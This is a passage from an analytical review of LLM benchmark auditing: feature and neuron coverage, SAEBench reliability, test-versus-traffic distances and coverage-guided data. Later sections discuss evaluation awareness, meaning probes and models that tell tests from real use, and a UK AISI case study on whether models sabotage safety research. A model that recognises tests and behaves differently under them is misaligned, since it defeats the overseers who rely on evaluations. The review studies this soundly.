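Using the best available dictionary may not avoid this problem, because some of the tests used to compare dictionaries may be unreliable. Researchers usually compare them with SAEBench, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its tests and advises against using two, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). TPP deletes the features most associated with one class, such as a profession, and checks whether a classifier for that class loses more accuracy than classifiers for other classes. SCR deletes features associated with a misleading cue and checks whether a biased classifier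 becomes more accurate.

Five runs of TPP on the same dictionary, with 50 features deleted, gave scores with a standard deviation of 23% of their mean. When Chanin deleted 500 features, scores on both TPP and SCR fell as the autoencoders trained. On synthetic data with known features, SCR scores were negatively correlated with the dictionary's true quality when many features were deleted.

The most reliable evaluation was sae-probes, which trains simple classifiers on a handful of features. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the original version of the test, and its scores varied by only 0.2% between runs. But even sae-probes did not reliably distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants clearly better than chance. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, and Ghosh and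 colleagues found that reconstruction can be good long before the features are reproducible.

SAEBench can therefore help an auditor reject a bad dictionary, but a slightly higher score is a poor reason to trust one dictionary's feature counts over another's. The six evaluations also don't test whether a second training run would find the same features.

### What Llama and Gemma agree on

Bohacek and colleagues defend their method on the grounds that it needs consistent themes and doesn't need identical features. They repeated the analysis with the activations and dictionary of Gemma 2 2B. Llama's dictionary has 2.8 times as many labelled features, and the two dictionaries describe different models, so any agreement can't come from a shared training run. They give these examples of matching results:

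| Result | Llama feature | Gemma feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | Explaining time requirements and duration | Dates and numeric sequences |
| Lowest scores | Differentiation notation | Numerical values, counts or measurements |
| Highest coverage | Start of a new conversation or topic | Start of a document |
| Highest coverage | Step-by-step mathematical explanations | Calculations about derivatives and factors |
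| Lowest coverage | Checking factual accuracy and consistency | Correctness and accuracy of answers |
| Lowest coverage | The assistant explaining how it handles information | Instructions or operational processes |

Some of these pairs are close, such as the two features for the start of a text. Others are only loosely related, such as the feature for an assistant's account of how it handles information and the one for operational processes in general. The team chose the pairs as illustrations and doesn't report how many of the extreme features had no counterpart. With thousands of features to choose from, some loosely related pairs would turn up by chance.

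The lists of missing features agree less well. Among the features missing from the whole suite, Llama's examples mostly concern the assistant itself, while Gemma's concern repeated characters, programming syntax, academic citations, data storage, and questions or uncertainty. The finding that benchmarks leave out an AI's discussion of itself may therefore depend partly on Goodfire's chat-trained dictionary. The results for LogicBench agree more closely, with features for mathematical or formal logic missing in both dictionaries.

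Themes are enough for someone looking for gaps, as long as they then read the items. Bohacek and colleagues confirmed MMLU's missing history topics by searching the questions, and they could have checked a gap suggested by another dictionary in the same way. With an unstable dictionary, this kind of auditor will follow some false leads and miss some gaps.

A coverage target, such as a rule that a benchmark must activate 80% of a dictionary's features, has no fixed meaning if retraining the autoencoder replaces most of those features. Redundancy scores have the same problem, because the Qwen team's formula divides by the size of the footprint. Ranking benchmarks by redundancy is a little safer, because doubling every footprint would not change the order. But dictionaries can also disagree about the order, so a developer needs to check a ranking against several of them before deleting any items.

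### Layer, pooling and threshold

An auditor who keeps the same model still has to choose a layer, a pooling rule and a threshold for calling a feature active. These choices alone can change a footprint considerably. Each layer has its own dictionary. Here are invented values for the five tokens of "What percentage are red?", including the question mark.

| Layer | Feature | Values on the five tokens | Last | Average | Maximum |
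|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | The word "what" | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Early | The word "percentage" | 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Early | Plural verbs | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Early | The word "red" | 0, 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Early | Question marks | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Late | Start of a text | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Late | Percentages | 0, 6, 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 6 |
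| Late | Colours | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Late | End of a question | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

The size of the footprint ranges from zero to five:

| Layer and threshold | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, above 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Early, above 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Late, above 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Late, above 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

No row or column is the correct one. The early layer describes the words, while the late one describes more of the meaning. A threshold of 1.5 is much stricter for an average than for a maximum.

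The three main feature studies each use a different pooling rule, and the layer can vary even within one study. Bohacek and colleagues analysed layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which Goodfire had chosen, and layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which they describe as a comparable depth. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 26, so the Gemma layer is noticeably further through its model. For future work, Bohacek and colleagues suggest an automated test of how much the layer matters.

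### Counting neurons instead

Neurons, the individual units in a model's MLP blocks, can be used as features without training a dictionary. A model has one fixed set of them, so there is no seed, data budget or dictionary size to choose. Several studies from 2026 dispute the usual objection that a single neuron responds to unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

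In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. With a low activation threshold, a question about locomotives could therefore make a benchmark appear to cover the *Titanic*.

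In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Its contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, which could make neurons easier to compare across layers than features from separate dictionaries.

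A neuron that contributes one concept at a time can still be active on unrelated subjects. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. An audit that counted shared neurons would find some overlap between a cybersecurity test and a Bible quiz. The automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so an auditor who relied on it would have trouble explaining the overlap.

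Neurons could be particularly useful for safety benchmarks because, unlike Goodfire's dictionary, they haven't had harmful content filtered out. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

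The threshold is a bigger problem for neurons than for features, because most neurons are at least slightly active on every token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, suggest a principled way to set it. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised "expert" blocks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. An auditor could count only the neurons needed to keep the rise in prediction error within a stated limit.

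*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed per token rises with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, it goes from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, which is 21.5% of that model's neurons. If each token used a random 21.5%, an item of 20 tokens would reach 99% of the neurons. Real tokens share many neurons, so the total would grow more slowly, but almost any benchmark might eventually reach nearly every neuron. An auditor would do better to record how often and how strongly each neuron is active than to count the neurons that a benchmark reaches.

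### A robustness check to publish

An audit could report how its findings change with the choices behind them. For example, three seeds, two dictionary sizes and two layers make 12 dictionaries, and combining these with three pooling rules and two thresholds gives 72 versions of the analysis. The model has to process the items only once, and applying each dictionary adds little compute. Training the dictionaries takes the most compute, although published collections such as Gemma Scope already include several sizes and layers for the same model.

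To compare gaps across dictionaries, the auditor could collect 50 passages about the suspected gap, such as compilers, and another 50 on other technical subjects. In each dictionary, the auditor would find the features that are much more active on the compiler passages, then check how many benchmark items activate them to a similar degree. This would work better than matching features one to one, and it would also work with neurons.

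The audit should publish the number of versions in which each gap appears, the number that agree on the order of any two benchmarks it compares, and the lowest and highest values of each coverage or redundancy figure. The 72 versions share the same items and model, so agreement among them isn't a test of statistical significance. But if compilation were missing from SWE-Bench in 70 of them, a developer would have good reason to read the items and consider adding some. If GSM8K were more redundant than another benchmark in only 40, the developer shouldn't use the feature score to decide which one to shrink.

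## Do test items resemble what users send?

SWE-Bench leaves out compilers, which matters more if developers often ask models for help with them. To find out how often they do, an auditor has to look at deployment traffic, the requests people or programs send to a model in real use. If a benchmark's items differ from that traffic, its score may not accurately predict how well the model will serve its users.

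### Measuring the distance between two sets

The simplest measure is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of benchmark items and those of user requests. This average means little without the averages within each set. Suppose the average between the sets is 0.05. If user requests also average 0.05 with one another, a benchmark item is typically as similar to a user request as another request would be. If they average 0.30, benchmark items are much less similar to user requests than those requests are to one another.

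Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, combines the three averages:

MMD² = K(A, A) + K(B, B) − 2K(A, B)

K(A, B) is the average similarity between a text from set A and a text from set B. If the benchmark items average 0.20 with one another, MMD² is 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.15 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. With cosine similarity, MMD compares only the centres of the two sets. It would find no difference between a set with all its points at 0 and a set with half at −1 and half at 1. Researchers therefore usually measure similarity as exp(−d² / 2σ²), where *d* is the distance between two texts and σ controls how quickly similarity falls as *d* grows. With this measure, MMD also detects differences in spread.

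Sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets onto a random line, sorts the values, pairs them in order and averages the gaps. If one set lands at 0, 1 and 5 and the other at 1, 2 and 9, the gaps are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2. The final distance is the average of these results over many random lines.

An auditor can also train a classifier to tell test items from user requests, then test it on new examples. An AUC of 0.5 means it can't distinguish them, and 1 means it always can. The test is sensitive, but any consistent difference can produce a high AUC, even a space at the end of every user request.

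### AdvBench and HarmBench against ordinary chat

Kaur used all of these measures except the classifier to compare the 520 prompts in AdvBench and 400 in HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 with TF-IDF and 0.19 with MiniLM. Their average similarity to the user queries was only 0.057 with TF-IDF and 0.055 with MiniLM.

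Kaur doesn't report how similar the user queries are to one another, on average. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the benchmarks fall outside the range of ordinary user queries or within a narrow part of it. The figure could be very low, because requests for recipes, Python code and birthday poems have little in common. From the MiniLM results, we can infer only that it is at least about 0.016, since the average similarity between two sets can't exceed the square root of the product of the average similarities within each set. If it were 0.05, user queries would be slightly more similar, on average, to AdvBench or HarmBench prompts than to one another.

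The distances are also hard to interpret. They ranged from 0.014 to 0.022 between AdvBench and HarmBench, and from 0.014 to 0.020 between these benchmarks and the user queries. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks together are not enough to establish what deployment looks like. But the same figures weaken the claim that the benchmarks are separate from ordinary chat, since the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the user queries. Comparing two random halves of the user queries would show how much of each distance is sampling noise.

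Kaur also cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly reflects ordinary use. Real traffic includes deliberate attacks, some in code, in other languages or disguised as role-play. AdvBench could be far from ordinary chat but close to those attacks, as its designers wanted. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

### How much traffic differs from itself

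Traffic from different users can differ a lot. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI models. It uses MAUVE, which groups embedded texts into clusters and compares how two sets are spread over them. MAUVE is near 1 for sets that match and near 0 for sets that barely overlap. Prompts from different periods had an average MAUVE of 0.54, and prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, averaged 0.05. Random splits gave clearly different values, so sampling noise can't explain the gaps.

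A benchmark with a MAUVE of 0.05 against Californian traffic would therefore be at least as close to it as traffic from another region typically is. The differences between users also mattered for training. Models fine-tuned on one group's prompts lost an average of 88% of comparisons with models fine-tuned on prompts from the group being tested. The groups differed in when people had started using the service and how much they wrote.

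The public collections cover only some users. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), WildChat's contributors agreed to share their conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Some of those visitors were presumably there to test the models, so part of this data comes from testing rather than ordinary use. WildChat also ends too early to show how people use recent coding agents.

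### Comparing topics and kinds of request

Labels can show how a benchmark differs from what users send, which a single distance between the two can't. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) used a language model to label climate questions by topic, what the user wanted and the form of answer expected. The user questions came from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ClimateQ&A, a service that answers climate questions from the French public. The benchmark was ClimaQA, whose questions a language model generated from textbooks.

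The topic profiles of the three user collections had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another. Kaur's comparison lacks this baseline, which makes the evidence that the benchmark differs from user questions much more convincing here. The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in ClimaQA than in the user collections. Fact lookups made up to 60% of the benchmark, about 40 percentage points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. These differences in purpose remained when the team compared only questions about atmospheric science, so differences in topic don't fully explain them.

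Some of the topic gap exists because ClimaQA is meant to test graduate-level climate science, so leaving out climate finance isn't a fault. But a developer who wanted to know how well a chatbot answers the public's questions about climate change would need another benchmark.

The close agreement among the three user collections is compatible with Seegmiller and Preum's low scores because the two studies compared different things. Seegmiller and Preum compared everything people wrote, while Liu and colleagues compared broad labels within one subject. Two groups can ask about energy policy equally often and still word their requests very differently.

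Studies of general use find similar gaps. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) reports that people often use language models to draft emails, summarise long documents and get feedback on their writing style, and argues that benchmarks neglect this work. It also warns that public prompt collections lean towards software developers. In one set from Anthropic, nearly two thirds of the high-use prompts concerned technical assistance, so a benchmark matched to that set would have the same imbalance.

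Even for length, the results differ, with user prompts longer than test items in one paper and shorter in another. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, average 499 tokens, compared with 92 in MT-Bench. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found that opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, had a median of 113 characters, while items from MMLU, GSM8K and the science test ARC had a median of 248. The results may differ partly because a few very long prompts raise an average but hardly affect a median.

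### Features in the chatbot arena

Bohacek and colleagues applied their feature method to Chatbot Arena conversations as well as fixed benchmarks. They counted an item as correct if Llama's answer beat the other model's.

In arena conversations, features for step-by-step mathematical explanations and numbered instructions had some of the highest coverage, while a feature for checking factual accuracy had some of the lowest. Mathematical explanations were also among the most covered features in the ten fixed benchmarks, and accuracy checking was among the least. This is weak evidence that arena conversations and benchmarks cover similar ground, because the paper gives only a few examples and doesn't calculate an overall distance between the two. Such features might also be unusually common or rare in almost any text.

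The two analyses aren't directly comparable either, because the team included answers for the arena but not for the main benchmarks. A long answer with numbered steps will activate a feature for numbered steps even if the user asked for something else. A fair comparison would use only the prompts and compare how often each feature occurs in each set, as Jiang and colleagues do for other datasets.

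### From a clean test to real use

Even with an accurate distance, a developer wouldn't know how test results carry over to users. If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, assuming the prompts are independent. Near-copies among the prompts would raise the bound. Kaur points out that this bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. It doesn't limit the harm rate in user traffic without a further assumption linking the test prompts to that traffic.

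Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to every prompt in Spanish, and 90% of its users write in Spanish. If a developer draws 520 test prompts from a pool in which only one in 10,000 is in Spanish, there is about a 95% chance that the test will include no Spanish prompts and so won't detect the problem.

One possible linking assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in traffic as in the test. The harm rate in traffic could then be at most ten times the rate on the test, or 5.7% in the AdvBench example. If some kinds of prompt could be 200 times as common, the limit would exceed 100% and would not rule out any harm rate.

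A classifier trained to tell test items from user requests could provide another link between the two. If the best possible classifier were right only 55% of the time on an equal mix of both, a model's failure rates on them could differ by at most 10 percentage points. That limit might be good enough for a test of general helpfulness, but not for a harm that should happen less than once in a thousand requests. The classifier an auditor trains also may not be the best possible one.

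A developer who knows the mix of requests users send can reweight a benchmark score to match it. Suppose a model gets 90% of fact questions right and 60% of everything else. On a benchmark with 60% fact questions, it scores 78%. If fact questions make up only 20% of what users ask, the reweighted score is 66%. This works only if the benchmark has enough items of each kind and the model does as well on test items as on real requests of the same kind.

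That last condition can fail even when the question is the same. *ChatBench* (2025) gave people MMLU questions to work through with a chatbot. The model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of the person and model together, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Users may send a question in pieces or leave out important details.

### What a probe detects

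Some researchers look inside the model for the difference between tests and real use. They are mostly interested in evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Their main tool is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they referred to a real user or an AI evaluator. They used it to separate WildChat prompts from those in MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 in all six models. They used probes with random directions as a control. Choosing the best of dozens of layers probably makes the result look stronger than it is, and at several layers the AUC was below 0.5, meaning the probe tended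 to rank the two sets in the wrong order. Heidari and colleagues also acknowledge that the two sets differ in topic, style and length.

Devbunova tested how much such a probe depends on format, using four sets of prompts: benchmark items, opening lines from the dialogue test MuTual, user requests from ShareGPT, and user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark items, such as questions with four options. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark items and the original user requests, and removed answers accidentally included in the rewritten requests.

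A standard probe learned from only the benchmark items and the original user requests. A paired probe learned from all four sets, so format no longer gave away the right label. The table shows the share of each set that the probes classified as tests, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Probe | Benchmark items | MuTual lines | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
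| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without a benchmark template barely changed the standard probe's output, so the probe was clearly detecting the template's format rather than the tone.

Devbunova interprets the paired probe's success as evidence that the model also carries a signal about context. This is less certain, because the probe was trained on examples from all four sources and could have learned to recognise the sources. The first line of a MuTual dialogue, without the question that follows, contains little to show that it comes from a test. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as a test, although all of them are. Those prompts are short requests in plain language, so their format resembles what users send, whatever their subject.

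In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models directly whether conversations came from tests or real use. The best AUC was 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four sets and some rewritten variants, the best fell to 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491 because it judged mainly by format. One model scored 0.329, which is further below chance than the best score was above it. Because scores varied this much, 0.622 is weak evidence that even the top model recognised the tests as tests.

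The same team argues that models nonetheless carry a signal that doesn't depend on format. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on altered questions about whether the model was under developer oversight, even though the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. But the alterations in this test only added the same instructions before or after every question, so the probe could still use any pattern in the original wording.

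On their format-controlled sets, probes built from contrasting pairs of prompts reached an AUC between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layer for ten Gemma models, but averaged only 0.46 to 0.60 over all layers. Some of the difference between tests and real use may therefore remain when format is controlled, but it is much smaller than the near-perfect results of standard probes suggest.

### A pilot with sparse-autoencoder features

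Nayan and colleagues also checked which features in Gemma 3 1B matched the direction their probe used to separate tests from real use. No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with that direction. A similarity of 0.20 means the feature accounts for 4% of the direction's squared length, so no single feature represented "this is a test". The features closest to the test side were associated with digits and capital letters, among other things.

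They also looked for features whose average activation differed most between test and user prompts. The results for two of them show how misleading such a comparison can be:

| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark items | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| User requests in benchmark format, formal tone | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| User requests | 13.8 | 1.0 |
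| User requests, formal tone | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| MuTual lines | 44.6 | 0.04 |

Feature 547 is more active on tests than on user prompts overall, but the table shows that the difference comes entirely from MuTual. The feature activates strongly on free-form text and weakly on anything in benchmark format. The paper describes it as responding to the layout of questions and answers, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

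Feature 15800 is the only one that singles out benchmark items, and the tokens most associated with it are words for "statement" in several languages. It may be active because some exam questions ask which of several statements is true. An auditor comparing a benchmark with user traffic could easily report this feature as a sign that the model recognises tests. Nayan and colleagues call the pilot exploratory and interpret most of the high-ranking features as formatting artefacts.

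### The same tasks in an artificial setting

A test can differ from real use in its tasks or in the setting around them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these differences in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, they tested whether models acting as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. Another language model played the user and invented the results of the tested model's tool calls.

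The team collected logs of its colleagues' work with Claude Code, a coding agent, and had a language model summarise the task in each log. The team then ran those tasks in the artificial setting. Because the real logs and the reruns involved similar tasks, any difference between them should come mainly from the setting.

When shown a rerun and a real log and asked which came from a test, most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could tell the sabotage tests from the real logs. The reruns and the sabotage tests had the same artificial setting, so the models must have recognized the sabotage tests by their tasks. In their explanations, models often mentioned that the situations were sensitive and the stakes high.

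This design isolates the effect of the setting, as Devbunova's rewritten requests isolate the effect of format. It is more useful than a single distance because the developer can see from it what to change. In this case, making the simulated tools more realistic would do little to hide the sabotage tests.

The comparison is limited because all the real logs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from staff at one institute, whose requests are not typical. Even where a model failed to pick out the test, a classifier trained on the transcripts or on the model's activations might do better. Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise their tests more easily.

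They also argue that recognition caused by the task may be unavoidable, because models probably don't yet do this kind of high-stakes work in real use. If models later receive the same tasks in deployment, they should become suspicious there too, so the test would still be a reasonable guide to their behaviour.

### When a test should differ from traffic

A test for rare, severe harms shouldn't copy the mix of requests in ordinary traffic. If one request in 100,000 asks for help with a serious attack, a developer would need to sample about ten million requests at random to collect 100 such requests. Harmful answers can also be rare. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass a test of 520 independent prompts 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

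Deliberate attacks can provide the same evidence with much less testing. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses would provide when deciding whether a model's harm rate is one in 1,000 or half that. The campaign separates safe models from unsafe ones even though it doesn't resemble normal use.

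The developer then needs traffic data, which shows how common the attacks are, to estimate how often users would encounter the harm. If the model complies with 20% of serious attack requests, and one request in 100,000 is a serious attack, it will comply with about two attacks per million requests. The test items should therefore resemble the attacks that people really attempt.

Most outsiders can't make this calculation because the companies that run the models hold the users' conversations. These can contain medical details, passwords and unpublished work, so companies have good reasons not to release them. WildChat avoids the problem by asking for consent, but people who agree to share their chats may write differently from those who refuse, and few would knowingly share a chat in which they attempted a crime. Souly and colleagues used their own institute's logs, which gave them realistic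 coding tasks but little idea of what people outside the institute ask.

A company could run the comparison itself and publish only summary statistics, such as the share of requests in each topic or the share that activates each feature. To protect privacy, it would have to leave out groups with very few users. Those groups would probably contain many of the rare and dangerous requests that safety testers most need to know about, so an outside auditor might need supervised access to those requests.

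## Do these audits make benchmarks better?

Suppose an auditor with access to real requests finds that users often want help with compilers, which SWE-Bench leaves out. The audit could lead to better coverage if the benchmark's makers add compiler tasks and the new version reveals something about models that the old one missed. It could also support a claim about what the benchmark measures, such as "this tests software engineering". Either can happen without the other. For example, questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis would improve MMLU's coverage of history even if models answered them by spotting implausible options rather than by knowing history.

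### Neuron coverage since 2017

Software engineers use code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing, to help judge how thorough the tests are. In 2017, Pei and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in DeepXplore, a testing framework that measures neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. Neuron coverage is much like a feature footprint, except that it counts neurons instead of features. Because it has a longer record, it is a useful guide to what such counts can do.

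Most of that record concerns image models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven versions of neuron coverage on language models. They report using five models but list six, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Some versions count neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold, and others count neurons whose activation falls outside its range in training.

The team first checked whether coverage tracks variety. They took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, then built a second set of the same size from a small part of the first plus slightly altered copies. They made a third, larger set in the same way as the second. The check succeeded if coverage was highest for the original texts and lowest for the smaller set with copies, which happened in 26 of 33 combinations of model and setting. A similar test comparing texts from one class with texts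 from two succeeded in 30 of 33.

In both tests, larger sets tend to score higher, as do more varied ones, because a larger set usually reaches more neurons. Comparing only sets of equal size gives a better result. In the values that Ren and colleagues print, the more varied set then has higher coverage in 30 and 31 of the 33 cases, and the rest are ties at 99% coverage or more. But the first test compares thousands of separate texts with thousands of near-copies, and text embeddings would probably also detect that difference.

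Coverage was much worse at detecting errors. The team altered texts either with "noise", which left the model's answer unchanged, or with adversarial changes, which made the answer wrong. If coverage were a good guide to failures, the adversarial changes should have raised it much more. In one group of models, noise raised the share of neurons outside their training range by 21.6 percentage points, and adversarial changes raised it by 22.1. Averaged across all criteria, adversarial changes raised coverage only slightly more than noise did. The difference was 0.32% according to the paper's summary and 0.28% according to its text, while its table implies about 0.23 percentage points. An input can therefore reach new neurons without being any more likely to expose a mistake.

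Coverage was more useful for steering a search. A program altered 1,000 starting texts to produce 10,000 new ones, and the team counted how many changed the model's answer. In the guided versions, the program went on altering any text that had increased coverage:

| Search | Texts that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neurons above a threshold | 1,604 |
| Guided by neurons above or below their training range | 1,815 |
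| Guided by neurons above their training range | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The combined search therefore gained 4.56 percentage points, the figure in the paper's abstract. The figure in the introduction is 3.35%, which matches none of the results. In relative terms, the combined search found 29% more such texts than random changes did, which could be a useful gain.

However, the random version seems to have altered only the starting texts, whereas the guided versions altered some texts repeatedly. A text that has been changed several times is more likely to get a different answer, and that answer may be correct for the changed text. Using three criteria at once also sends more texts back for another round. A fair control would send back the same number of texts, chosen at random.

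Code coverage has a similar history. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, for tests written by people, the link between coverage and finding real bugs can largely disappear after adjusting for the number of tests. Its own experiments, on tests written by language models, found little sign that the number of tests was the main explanation for the link. Size might also confound the redundancy measures in *Qwen-Scope*.

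### Training data written to fill gaps

The best results from filling feature gaps come from training data. *Less is Enough* starts with a large reference collection of texts relevant to a task, such as detecting toxic requests. A language model, GPT-4o mini, judges which features are relevant. Coverage is then the share of the relevant features in the reference collection that the training data also activates:

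coverage = |F_train| / |F_reference|

If the reference texts activate 200 relevant features and the training data activates 120 of them, coverage is 60% and 80 features are missing. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few examples from the feature's label. The method then prompts the language model for more examples, using one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly as a guide. It keeps only those that activate the feature strongly enough. For instance, one feature responds to people asking how to cheat in an exam, and one of the new examples is a request for help writing a story about doing so.

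Training on the new examples improved results on all four tasks in the paper. Accuracy at predicting which answer people prefer rose from 62.9% to 76.2%. On a test of following instructions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, rose from 1.8% to 20.3%. Two measures of how well researchers could steer the model's behaviour also improved.

The results for detecting toxicity are less clear. On a score that rewards ranking toxic texts above harmless ones, one table shows a rise from 39.0 to 62.6, but another shows a rise from 39.0 to only 49.1. The settings may have differed, but the discrepancy matters because the best rival method scored 58.8, which falls between the two results.

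A controlled comparison is better evidence that coverage itself helped. The researchers fixed the number of new examples at 200 and varied the share of missing features those examples covered from 30% to 100%. Performance rose steadily with coverage, so the amount of data can't explain the improvement.

These gains all concern training data, so they don't show that filling feature gaps improves a test. A model may already handle the missing subject well, and a new test item would then only confirm that.

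Bohacek and colleagues suggest a similar approach for benchmarks. Developers could give a language model the labels of underrepresented features and ask for new items, or artificially activate those features while the model writes. Each new item would need a correct answer and a scoring rule. If developers kept only the items that activated the target features, feature coverage would rise automatically, so the increase wouldn't be evidence that the benchmark had improved.

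The approach may also work poorly for the abilities many benchmarks test. *Less is Enough* concedes that features from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, and cites weak preliminary results on GSM8K and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

### Benchmarks changed with the help of embeddings

No one appears to have published the most direct test, in which a benchmark's makers add items to fill gaps found by a feature or embedding audit and compare results before and after. Bohacek and colleagues found gaps in SWE-Bench and MMLU but left writing new items to future work.

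Some developers use embeddings to check a new benchmark without changing it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) clustered its machine-written questions into 12 topics, looked for duplicates within them and found none. The clusters showed that the questions lean towards current affairs and away from science and technology, because the system had started from news articles. The paper's justification is that forecasts about current affairs have clear practical value.

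The closest thing to a before-and-after result comes from removing items. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) applied three filters to the science test ARC, to MMLU and to CommonsenseQA. The first removed most of the items that seven strong models all answered correctly with high confidence. The second removed items that all seven could answer from the options alone. The third used embeddings to find groups of similar items and removed half of each group. The researchers then correlated the scores of 29 models with their ratings in Chatbot Arena:

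| Benchmark | Items before | Items after | Correlation before | Correlation after | Random subset of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

Only ARC improved noticeably, and there's no way to tell how much of the improvement came from embeddings. On ARC, the filter for easy items caught 64% of the benchmark and the similarity filter caught 13%. If all 29 models had answered every removed item correctly, the correlation would have stayed the same, because each new score would have been the same linear function of the old one. The improvement must come from removed items on which the models differed. Testing the similarity filter alone would show whether any of those items were near-copies.

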